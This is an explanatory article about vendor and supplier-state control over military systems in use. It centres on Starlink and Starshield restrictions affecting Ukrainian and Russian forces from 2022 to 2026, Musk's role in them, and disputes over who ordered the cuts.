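# Vendor control over fielded military capabilities, from Starlink in Ukraine to fears of weapon kill switches

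## What control over a delivered weapon consists of

Vendor control over fielded military capabilities is the power that a company, or the government behind it, keeps over a weapon or service after armed forces have started using it. Vendors have little such power over rifles and shells. They have much more over a drone flown through a satellite link or a fighter whose computers need fresh data about enemy radars, because each works fully only while someone outside the user's forces keeps providing the link or the data. Buyers of foreign arms have long worried about this control, and the war in Ukraine and European doubts about American support since 2025 have made it a practical concern.

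In the night leading into 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones and vehicles began losing their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's government and military service, which uses the same satellites as its commercial internet service, Starlink. Ukraine's forces had received no notice, according to a defence ministry official cited in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Terminals, the antenna units that talk to the satellites, dropped out above a speed that ranged from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps told Reuters that the link could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h and that its units had cancelled missions (The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, 2026). By 15 October terminals worked in motion again, but only up to about 160 km/h, while the Russian jet-powered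 drones that Ukraine's interceptor drones chase fly at about 400 km/h.

Nothing on the drones seems to have broken. Ukraine sent Starshield-connected vehicles to other parts of Europe for speed tests, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said they worked normally there. A hardware fault would have continued wherever the vehicles went, so the test suggests that somebody far from the front had changed a setting that restricted service by territory. Who ordered the change remains in dispute.

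### The company and the government behind it

The vendor is the company that supplies a military capability and keeps a role in running or supporting it after delivery. The supplier state is the government whose laws, licences or orders can direct that company. For Starshield, the vendor is SpaceX and the supplier state is the United States.

Export law is the supplier state's most general means of control. Arms exports usually need a government's permission, which tends to cover much more than the first delivery. Under the American International Traffic in Arms Regulations, technical data and help with repair or maintenance also count as controlled exports, and the State Department can suspend or revoke its approval. A vendor that kept providing them would then be breaking the law, so the government can cut off support without touching the weapon. Export control also affects how the hardware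 is built. According to *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, a March 2025 analysis from the defence news site TWZ, many of the F-35 fighter's electronic boxes are sealed for this reason and have to go back to designated facilities for maintenance.

A supplier can withhold weapons that a buyer has already paid for. In 2019, after Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, the US government expelled it from the F-35 programme with support from other partners. The US blocked delivery of jets and parts Turkey had already paid for, and Turkish manufacturers lost their place in the supply chain.

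The other route is through contracts, where the government is often a customer. In many large American arms deals, the foreign buyer signs with Washington and Washington signs with the manufacturer, so the vendor answers to its own government. Something similar may hold for Starshield. The Pentagon is its biggest customer, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026), and Musk wrote that the systems are "owned and controlled by the US government". If that is right, Washington did not need licensing power in October, because an owner can simply give an instruction. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, instead cited Starshield's "terms of service", according to *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute* (Carter, 2026).

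Terms of service can give a vendor grounds to act on its own. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Musk accused Kyiv of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and said that this "loophole" was now closed. Owning technical data also gives vendors control. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, and to a lesser extent the engine maker Pratt & Whitney kept key data rights, which give them a say over what maintenance anyone may do outside contractor-run facilities.

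A contract also gives the user some protection. TWZ observes that if Washington used the F-35's computer network to ground a customer's jets, if that is feasible, it would breach its agreements and might endanger the rest of the fleet. Commercial dependence also runs in the other direction. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer quoted by TWZ, pointed out that the British arms company BAE Systems took 42% of its 2023 revenue from the United States and only 26% from the United Kingdom. These consequences could harm the supplier state, but they would not prevent it from acting, and any compensation for a breach would come long after the battle. Ukraine's position is weaker than a paying customer's because it fights partly with what Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, calls "donated equipment and services", and a force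 that did not sign the contract has little to enforce.

### Five things a weapon needs from outside

The outside inputs to a modern weapon fall into five groups: connection, navigation signal, data, software and keys, and parts and repair. They differ most in their time to effect, meaning how long after a supplier withdraws an input the user's capability is seriously reduced. That time depends largely on how much of the input the user can store. An air force can stockpile spare parts, for example, but not a live satellite link. The times below are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

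| Input | Example | What the user still has after a cut | Rough time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | The satellite link through which a pilot flies a drone | Other radios, and whatever the drone can do alone | Seconds |
| Navigation signal | GPS signals for a guided bomb | Onboard motion sensors, whose error grows | Seconds to minutes |
| Data | Warnings of missile launches; files describing enemy radars | The last copy received | Hours for warnings, weeks or months for radar files |
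| Software and keys | Cryptographic keys for a secure radio | The installed version, and keys until they expire | Days to weeks |
| Parts and repair | Replacement electronics for a fighter | Stocks, and parts from other aircraft | Weeks to months |

The evidence for control through connection is good because it comes from both sides of the same war. In early February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, working with Musk, introduced mandatory verification of Starlink terminals in Ukraine, and the unregistered terminals that Russian troops had been using stopped working. *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, quotes a Russian soldier's complaint: "In a single night we completely descended into the Stone Age." Within days Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, reported that Russian assaults had stalled in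 several sectors. He is hardly a neutral observer, but the Russian complaints support his account of how quickly the shutdown took effect. The damage also lasted. In March an interviewee told The Moscow Times (2026) that the shutdown had deprived the Russian army of its Starlink-linked targeting for medium- and long-range attack drones.

Restricting a connection can disable weapons that have no terminal of their own. One Ukrainian commander said the October speed cap had halted his unit's strikes with Hornet drones, some of which relied on a single Starlink-equipped drone to relay signals to the others through a mesh network, so one slow terminal could stop the whole group. But withdrawing an input affects only the capabilities that depend on it, and these may not be the ones at issue. Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries, but the cap could not affect those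 strikes because Starlink does not work inside Russia and the drones used there communicate by other means.

Losing a navigation signal affects a weapon almost as quickly. A GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of signals that American military satellites broadcast. Without them it loses its fix within seconds, and a guided bomb has to fall back on inertial sensors, which track the bomb's motion but grow less accurate over time. They may be accurate enough for a short flight, but usually not for one of hundreds of kilometres without some other correction.

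How soon a data cutoff hurts depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. A warning that a missile has left its launcher is worthless a few minutes later, so a defender who stops receiving warnings feels the loss at the next attack. A file describing enemy radars keeps most of its value until the enemy moves or alters them. The United States paused some intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. Townley and Powell, who teach military education at the University of Portsmouth, suggested that the pause, together with talk that Musk might switch off Starlink, may have added to the pressure on Kyiv to accept an American ceasefire plan. A supplier can also gain some leverage by threatening a cutoff without carrying it out. In October 2026, Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to withhold warnings of Russian missile launches, while President Trump said on 14 October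 that sharing continued.

Secure radios and military satellite receivers need cryptographic keys that expire on a schedule. A force that stops receiving new keys can keep using the equipment until the old ones expire, so, unusually, it may know the date of failure in advance. Ordinary software keeps running without updates, but its faults go uncorrected and it gains no support for newer weapons.

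Withholding parts and repair takes the longest of the five inputs to have an effect, though the effect may still come quickly. TWZ argues that an F-35 fleet without American support would quickly start to become unusable, and that the jets still flying on stored and scavenged parts would have far weaker capabilities. Its editor, Tyler Rogoway, put the general rule as "The more advanced the faster the degradation." That is plausible, since an advanced weapon depends on more of the five inputs at once, but TWZ gives no figure in days or months. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 program before it took delivery of its jets, so its case doesn't show how fast a fleet would degrade either.

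One supplier state often controls several of the inputs a weapon needs. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, criticized the narrow focus on the F-35 for this reason. If a country also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions, he wrote, the jet's software and data are not its main problem.

### Denial and command

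Everything so far concerns denial, which means stopping or degrading a capability so that its user cannot rely on it. Command, by contrast, means making a capability do something its user did not order, such as move or fire.

The speed cap was a form of denial. "The drones kept moving, but these interruptions made them harder to control," the 7th Corps said. Other accounts were more dramatic, and CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) describes drones stopping in midflight and falling from the sky. Nobody outside Ukraine was flying them. It would have been command if an outsider had taken over one of those drones in the air and sent it at a target of the outsider's choosing, but no account of the October events describes this.

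The power to deny the use of a weapon does not include the power to command it, because command requires more. A network operator can deny a drone its link by ceasing to carry its traffic, even if it cannot read that traffic. To command the drone, the operator would have to send messages that the drone accepts as its pilot's. That requires knowledge of the control format and, if the drone's makers have properly encrypted and authenticated the link, the pilot's keys. The weapon must also have a function that acts on remote orders, and a piloted fighter generally has none for steering or firing. In March 2025 General Frederik Vansina, then Belgium's chief of defence, responded to rumours about the F-35 by saying that it "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". A kill switch, a built-in function that lets an outsider disable a weapon remotely and at once, would only be a quick form of denial.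 TWZ found no evidence that the F-35 has one.

The gap between denial and command is narrower for some inputs than for others. Withholding spare parts cannot steer a weapon, but false data can influence where it goes. TWZ has warned that a cyberattack might feed bad information into the F-35's logistics network, which also supplies pilots with their planned routes. A pilot who trusts a corrupted route would still be flying the aircraft, but might fly into range of a missile battery that the map omits. Software comes closest to command, because whoever can write and sign an update that a weapon will install may be able to change what the weapon does, including which orders it accepts. A vendor that only carries messages generally has no such path from denial to command, provided the messages are properly protected.

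### Four questions about any lever

A lever here is any means by which an outsider can deny or command a capability. The main things to know about a lever are who can pull it, how fast it works, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the user can tell who pulled it.

Control over a delivered weapon is usually split between people with the authority to order a cut in service and people with the technical access to make it. Officials told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House and reached the leaders of the Defense Department as a message that the service needed to be slowed. They did not specify who had made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out. A hacker or anyone else who gained technical access could make the same cut without any authority.

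The effect of a cutoff depends partly on whether it works faster than the user can adapt. One that takes effect in seconds without warning can disrupt missions already in the air, while one that takes months leaves the user time to find another supplier or give the supplier state what it wants. But even a slow cutoff can do serious damage if the weapon takes longer to replace. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

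A vendor can easily reverse a change to a setting, which also makes the change easy to repeat. The first Starshield cap lasted ten days and returned nearly three weeks after Kyiv had regained full speed, according to Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*. In mid-November two Ukrainian soldiers told Cook that it was still in force. Restoring service does not bring back a cancelled mission, and the user now has to plan for the next interruption. Expulsion from a supply chain is much harder to undo. Turkey was still negotiating its return to the F-35 programme in 2025, six years after its removal, and had meanwhile flown its own stealth fighter.

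Attribution has proved the hardest of the four for Ukraine. A refused export licence can normally be traced to a named official, but when a link drops, a deliberate cap, a software fault and enemy jamming can look much alike from the cockpit or control station. When the trouble returned in November, a SpaceX official told Altman that "There has been no change", and Zelensky said the company had blamed a technical issue, an explanation he did not believe. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* that Musk says he restricted only Starlink. On 1 December, almost seven weeks after the first failures, a senior NATO official said the alliance had not yet determined who was deciding to restrict the service, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine* (2026).

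## How Starlink decides which terminals may connect

To enforce a speed limit on terminals in Ukraine but not in the rest of Europe, an operator has to tell terminals apart, know roughly where each one is and how fast it is moving, and change the rules remotely. SpaceX can do all of this with Starlink. The company keeps the details secret, so most of what outsiders know comes from its regulatory filings, one of its patents, measurements of the network, and software that researchers have extracted from terminals.

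### From the dish to the control software

Suppose a drone is sending video to its pilot over Starlink. The drone's terminal aims a radio beam at a satellite, usually more than 550 km up. The satellite usually relays the signal straight down to a ground station in view, according to *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024). Satellites can also pass traffic to one another over optical links. The ground station forwards the video over land to a point of presence, a site where Starlink's network joins the rest of the internet. In *Software-Defined Internet Integration of Satellite Networks (SDISN)*, Menth, Flüchter and Haala (2026) infer from published measurements that all traffic to and from a terminal goes through one assigned point of presence. Customers cannot choose theirs, and it may be in another country. The one in Sofia serves users in 29 regions of Europe,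 Asia and Africa.

SpaceX's software largely determines which satellite carries a terminal's signal. *Making Sense of Constellations* (Nithyanand, 2023) found that a global controller allocates a satellite to each terminal every 15 seconds, based on load, the satellite's charge and other factors. A SpaceX patent describes a similar controller that schedules satellites for fixed hexagonal areas of ground, called cells, and distributes the schedule five to ten minutes ahead. Menth and colleagues caution that the working network may differ from the patent, though several research teams have detected the 15-second interval. If the network works as the patent describes, SpaceX could end service to a whole area by scheduling no satellites for its cells.

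SpaceX can refuse one terminal and serve its neighbour because each terminal stores a cryptographic identity in secure hardware. In a document inviting security researchers to test its system, Starlink compares this identity to a phone's SIM card and says it can revoke the identity if a device misbehaves. Quarkslab, a security company that analysed the terminal's software, found a program that probably uses the secure chip to set up an encrypted tunnel for the user's traffic, and others that exchange data with Starlink's cloud services. The customer's account separately ties the terminal to a name and a service plan, so SpaceX can also refuse a genuine terminal if its account has the wrong plan.

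How SpaceX learns a terminal's position and speed is less clear. According to Starlink's document, the terminal calculates its own location precisely but sends the satellite only its cell, which leaves open what it sends to the company's central services. Users can also forge what a terminal reports. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, Russian operators once defeated a limit of about 40 km/h by adding circuit boards that falsified the terminal's speed, and Starlink now measures speed from its own satellites instead. DroneXL's source was Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist, rather than SpaceX, but measuring speed this way is plausible because Starlink's signals can be used for positioning. Some customers were getting rough location estimates from them until SpaceX removed the feature in spring 2026, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Researchers Can Still Exploit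 Starlink for PNT* (2026).

SpaceX can also order a single terminal to stop transmitting. SpaceX Services' *Application for Blanket Licensed High Performance Earth Stations in Motion* (2021), which asked the American telecommunications regulator to license a new model for vehicles, ships and aircraft, describes a control centre in the United States that would monitor every such terminal. Each terminal would stop transmitting within 100 milliseconds of receiving a "disable transmission" command. SpaceX would also use GPS or something similar to keep the terminals off certain frequencies near radio observatories, which amounts to a small geofence. American rules require these controls to prevent radio interference, so they are not evidence of a plan to police battlefields, but the stop command would work whatever the operator's reason for sending it.

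Starlink depends so heavily on central software that a fault there can affect users worldwide. On 24 July 2025, users on several continents lost service for about two and a half hours. *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, rules out broken satellites as the cause. A Starlink satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes, so a hardware fault would have come and gone in each region as faulty and working satellites passed overhead. Instead, every region failed at once and stayed down for longer than an orbit. Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice president of engineering, blamed a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". SpaceX reportedly told resellers that the outage began with an upgrade to the ground computers that run the constellation.

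Starlink had more than 6 million users in roughly 140 countries and territories at the time, according to Daily Maverick (2025). SpaceX did not disclose how many of them lost service, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025). Some terminals did connect briefly. Ukrainian forces along the front suffered a complete communications blackout that disrupted drone flights and reconnaissance, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Fully Restores Starlink Service and Probes Software Failure*. Ukraine's army lost its links because it depended on the same control software as every other customer, and nothing suggests that anyone was targeting Ukraine that evening.

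### Geofence, speed cap and whitelist

A geofence allows or blocks service based on a device's location. SpaceX uses one to keep Starlink from working inside Russia, and *Russian drones use Starlink* quotes Musk saying in February 2024 that its satellites "will not close the link in Russia". The geofence blocks every terminal in the area, whoever owns it. Ukrainian units reportedly lost their Starlink-based command system during the 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026).

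Geofencing works badly where two armies are close together, because a misplaced boundary either cuts off the defenders or serves the invaders. SpaceX restricted coverage near Crimea and Kherson in 2022, but in later years Russian troops could still use smuggled terminals at the front. Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, warned in February 2024 that cutting off Starlink in frontline areas would be "catastrophic" for Ukrainian drone operations. Outsiders can do little to map the boundary. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) located 3,722 Starlink routers in Ukraine from their Wi-Fi identifiers and found one in occupied Simferopol, but a router can broadcast Wi-Fi without a satellite link, so its presence doesn't show that Starlink worked there.

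A speed cap is meant to detect drones by how they move. Ukraine had already used the same idea on its mobile phone networks. When Russia put modems with Ukrainian SIM cards into its drones, Ukraine looked for cards moving at high speed and disabled them. SpaceX also uses speed limits to sell more expensive plans. In November 2025 it cut the top speed for its ordinary mobile plans from 550 to 450 mph, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). By March 2026 the limit was 100 mph (160 km/h), and pilots who wanted to go faster could buy aviation plans at $250 or $1,000 a month. AIN's *Starlink Mini Aviation Users Facing Large Service Price Increase* (2026) quotes the company's notice to pilots: "Your Starlink has recently been detected operating at high speeds." So by then SpaceX was comparing individual terminals' speeds with their owners' plans.

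The speed cap also blocks friendly drones that fly fast, but it doesn't stop a stationary hostile command post or most of the small drones that pilots fly slowly near the front. Users can avoid being blocked by falsifying their speed, as the Russians did, or by flying slower. A customer on good terms with SpaceX can pay for a faster plan or ask for an exemption.

A whitelist cuts off unapproved terminals even at a command post, because the operator refuses every device that is not on the list, whatever its location or speed. But legitimate users who have not registered also lose service, and an enemy who can get a terminal onto the list keeps service.

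### The February 2026 cut-off

By 2023, terminals smuggled through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf had reached Russian frontline troops. The buyers activated them on accounts registered outside Russia (Lapaiev 2026, *Ukraine Responds to Russia’s Starlink Use*). Russian units streamed drone video to command posts far behind the front, where officers watched it and directed individual soldiers by radio or text message. Some units mounted equipment on horses to create mobile access points, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

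In autumn 2025 Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, began fitting Starlink to the cheap Molniya-2 drone so it could hunt targets 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines. The jam-resistant link let an operator watch through the drone's camera and steer in real time. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian logistics in January 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) attributes this mainly to the addition of Starlink. On 27 January drones reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

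Two days later Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced that his team had contacted SpaceX. By 31 January terminals in Ukraine were cutting out when they moved too fast and displaying a message to slow down. Reports of the threshold differ. Lapaiev gives 75 km/h and DroneXL about 75 to 90 km/h, while Meduza describes a terminal that rebooted after exceeding 90 km/h for two minutes. A drone at 90 km/h covers 3 km in two minutes, so if Meduza is right, an attack already close to its target might still have succeeded, but a long flight under continuous control would not.

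The emergency cap also affected Ukrainian units, whose heavy bomber drones also carried Starlink terminals. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence ministry, apologised to them and called the measure temporary, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026). The cap did not affect the terminals in Russian trenches and headquarters.

Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* reports that on 2 February Fedorov announced the whitelist, which Ukraine's cabinet approved. Soldiers submitted their terminals' details through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. Businesses were to use Diia, the state's online portal, and civilians had to go to a government service centre. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* explains that civilians could not register online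 for security reasons, presumably because a Russian agent could then have registered terminals from anywhere. The first batch contained all terminals submitted by the end of 3 February. Ukraine's government decided which terminals to list but needed SpaceX to block the rest.

Russian military bloggers began reporting lost connections on 4 February, and by the next day at least nine had described a widespread outage, according to The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026). Starlink traffic in Ukraine also dropped sharply on 4 February and then averaged 25 to 30% of its earlier level, according to data from the analyst Doug Madory and the internet company Cloudflare cited in Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*. Militarnyi took the lack of recovery as a sign that Russia had found no way around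 the block. But the figures don't separate Russian traffic from Ukrainian. Meduza reports that Ukrainian forces had many more unverified terminals than Russian forces, and civilians had some too, so part of the drop was probably Ukrainian.

### What the cut-off did to Russian operations

The best evidence of disruption comes from the Russian side, which had no reason to exaggerate it. The pro-war commentator Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to its 2022 level. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports that journalists from the publisher Axel Springer heard a Russian soldier complain in messages that "basically no one has internet at all". In *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026), a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander said that Russian drone pilots now had to pass information by radio, which he could intercept.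 Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, denied that the drone forces were affected, but pro-war bloggers mocked the official denials.

The evidence that the shutdown reduced Russian assaults is weaker. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February, but 1 February was unusually high, since the average for January and February was about 180 a day. The fall also began two days before the unregistered terminals lost service. The evidence better supports a local, temporary drop. Commanders about 80 km east of Zaporizhzhia reported fewer Russian assaults for three to four days after the shutdown, according to Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances*. A partisan group's account that 12 Russian soldiers died under fire from their own side after losing communications remains unconfirmed.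 TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* repeats it with the warning that the site could not verify it.

Ukraine gained ground that month. Calculations from Institute for the Study of War data show that it retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, while a more conservative estimate is 49. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), an analysis from a Warsaw research centre, records that some Ukrainian sources disputed the early reports of an advance near Dobropillia. NATO officials linked the Ukrainian successes directly to the shutdown. But The Insider points out that Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, and nobody can say how far they would have advanced if the Russians had still had Starlink.

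The cut-off's effect on Starlink-guided drones is easier to see. Rubicon stopped publishing videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear, which it had posted regularly since late 2025, and Ukrainian soldiers noticed that the Molniya drones had disappeared from the Dnipropetrovsk region. Estimates for drones in general are lower and less certain. According to *Russian Drone Attacks Drop 15% Due To Starlink Cutoff* (Low, 2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, the cut-off reduced Russian drone surveillance and attacks by as much as 15%. The German Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung judged that attacks near the front had become 20 to 40% less effective.

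Russia's command system survived the loss of Starlink. The newsletter Events in Ukraine (2026) noted that most Russian military channels estimated Starlink's share of army communications at only about 10%, and Russian units still had radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cable. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". As substitutes, Gazprom's satellite dishes were slow, expensive and large enough to reveal a command post, and Ukrainian drones attacked the new communication lines. Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its command arrangements.

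### Blocked allies and false registrations

Ukraine had an estimated 200,000 Starlink terminals, and fewer than half had come through official channels. Volunteers and soldiers had bought many of the others. "Half the stuff is off the books", one service member told Euromaidan Press. Earlier attempts to count the army's terminals had failed because soldiers feared that their commanders would take the equipment away.

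Some Ukrainian military terminals lost service in February. A soldier quoted by TWZ described disconnections "at some places" where units had not yet registered, and Beskrestnov also said the problem was limited to terminals that had missed registration, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Neither said how many terminals were affected. Registering did not restore service immediately because officials updated the list only once a day, and they told users to allow up to 48 hours. Civilians queued at service centres that Russian strikes had left on backup power. Users could not check whether a terminal was on the list, and the ministry declined to explain how anyone could appeal.

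The Russians responded mainly by finding Ukrainians who would register terminals for them. Some did it for money, and Ukrainian officials said Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing it. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. When Ukraine catches someone doing this, it blocks every terminal they have registered. A Ukrainian hacker group offered Russians fake registration services, and said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

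### The exemption for military accounts

The speed cap in Ukraine stayed in place alongside the whitelist. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi for *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that terminals there still lost their connection at speeds averaging just over 70 km/h. The cap would have grounded many of Ukraine's own Starlink-guided drones, so the military used Starshield accounts, which were exempt from it. Only a few thousand terminals in Ukraine had these accounts in early 2026.

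Under this arrangement, the slow speed was the default and the fast speed was an exception attached to an account. Anyone able to edit those accounts could slow Ukraine's drones by withdrawing the exception, without writing a new rule or sending a command to any drone. The failures of October 2026 fit this explanation. At least three units first lost their connections at 75 km/h, close to the cap on ordinary terminals in Ukraine. The later limit of 100 mph, which Beskrestnov reported in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), is the same as the worldwide limit on SpaceX's ordinary mobile plans.

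This is an inference from the numbers, and on 14 October Lyukov himself did not rule out a software fault. But Kyiv's response also suggests the limit depended on the account. Beskrestnov told the Associated Press that Ukraine was discussing either removing the cap or switching to a more expensive aircraft package, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Says Starshield Speed Limit Disrupted Drone Missions* (2026).

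## Who ordered the Starlink and Starshield restrictions in Ukraine

Three times since 2022, Ukrainian forces have lacked coverage or speed they had counted on, and each time people disputed who had made the decision. Elon Musk made it in both 2022 cases, according to his own account of Crimea and Reuters' account of the incident near Kherson. The US government has since bought some control over Ukraine's military terminals, and nobody has established who ordered the restrictions that began in October 2026.

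### Crimea, 2022

In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive-laden sea drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea, and the attack failed. In an extract from his biography *Elon Musk*, published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, so he "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 km of the Crimean coast. According to Isaacson, the drones then "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly".

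Musk immediately objected that Starlink had not been active in those regions and that "SpaceX did not deactivate anything", as quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. He said Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request for coverage as far as Sevastopol, where the fleet was anchored, and that he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

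*Elon Musk's biography author Walter Isaacson is already forced to correct one controversial detail* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how Isaacson corrected himself in two steps. On 8 September he wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage extended to Crimea. The next day he admitted that he had also misunderstood the timing. He had thought Musk made the policy on the night of the attack, but Musk "now says that the policy had been implemented earlier". The correction therefore relies on Musk's word, as did much of the original story.

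The corrected versions don't quite agree either. According to The Daily Wire, the Washington Post, which had published the extract, added a note that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near Crimea before the attack and then refused to activate it. "Disabled" implies that the coverage had once worked, but Musk said it had never been on. Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* took the note to mean an earlier shutdown. Neither version cites a network record showing whether coverage had ever been on.

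Musk gave a further reason at a conference on 11 September 2023. He said that American sanctions on Russia barred SpaceX from activating Starlink in Crimea without the US government's explicit approval, and that Ukraine's request had come in the middle of the night with no warning. He also said that he would have obeyed a presidential directive to switch coverage on, but that none came. Snopes (2023) asked the US Treasury whether the sanctions had this effect but had received no reply when it published.

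Sanctions could explain why coverage was off, and fear of escalation could explain why Musk did not try to get it turned on. But the two reasons imply different answers about who had authority. If the sanctions applied, only the US government could lawfully have granted Ukraine's request. If they did not, Musk alone decided whether a foreign army's attack could go ahead, which is roughly how the New York Times interpreted his reply. In either case, if the corrected account is right, nobody changed a setting that night, and Ukraine's planners had not known where coverage ended.

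The senators who took up the matter were most concerned that no official had made the decision. Jack Reed, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that "neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on national security, according to Fortune (2023). Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren, two other Democrats on the committee, pressed the Pentagon to explain why Musk had made the decision.

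### Kherson, September 2022

The Kherson report is more serious because it describes Musk ordering a shutdown of working terminals. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, a town east of the city of Kherson. According to a July 2025 Reuters investigation, carried in ARISE News' *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown*, Musk told Michael Nicolls, a senior SpaceX engineer, to cut coverage in areas that included Kherson. Nicolls reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this," and they deactivated at least 100 terminals.

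The hexagonal cells that showed coverage in those areas, including some in Russian-held parts of Donetsk province, went dark on SpaceX's internal displays. Cutting service by cell would fit what outsiders know about how Starlink allocates its satellites, and it would have spared SpaceX from having to identify which terminals belonged to which Ukrainian units.

A hundred terminals was only about 1% of the 10,000 Ukraine had received by that May, but the units around Beryslav depended on them. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery crews lost the targeting that Starlink helped provide. "The encirclement stalled entirely," a Ukrainian military official told Reuters. "It failed." Ukraine still retook Beryslav and Kherson that autumn, so the shutdown at most delayed the advance, though a delay may have let Russian troops escape. Zadorozhnyy writes in *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown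 during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* that Reuters' sources put the decision down to fear that a Ukrainian success would provoke a nuclear response. Isaacson had attributed the same motive to Musk over Crimea.

Reuters' sources were all anonymous. Three people familiar with the order described it, and several people on the Ukrainian side separately described the blackout. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error and declined to answer detailed questions. Musk and Nicolls did not respond. Four months before the report, Musk had written that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals" however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine. That was a promise about the future, but he also wrote "We would never do such a thing", which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account.

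Some of the failures that autumn may not have been deliberate. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that Musk used the terminals' locations to limit service along the front as the line moved. Troops who advanced faster than the boundary would have lost their connection without anyone ordering a new cut. Fedorov, then the digital minister, and members of the armed forces asked SpaceX to restore service where the army was advancing, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Pentagon will buy Starlink terminals for Ukraine* (2023). But a lagging boundary would not explain an instruction to engineers or cells that went dark on SpaceX's own displays. Reuters is therefore probably right about the order, though the claim that the order caused the encirclement to fail depends mostly on one official's judgement.

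Ukraine also lost service on about 1,300 terminals at the end of 2022 because the government could not pay the monthly fee of $2,500 for each, or about $3.25 million in total. It had obtained these terminals through a British supplier.

### Washington buys a say

The Pentagon responded by becoming SpaceX's customer for the most important terminals. In June 2023 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, approved a deal for 400 to 500 new terminals and their service. Two people familiar with the contract told the New York Times that it gave the Pentagon control over the signal settings inside Ukraine, so that Ukrainian forces could carry out missions without fear of interruption. The Pentagon probably paid through its main fund for military aid to Ukraine, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX to Provide Satcom Terminals, Services for Ukraine Military Under Pentagon Contract* (2023). Bloomberg Law's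 *Pentagon Says Starlink Ukraine Contract Is Worth $23 Million* (2024) reported that the contract was worth $23 million and ran until May 2024.

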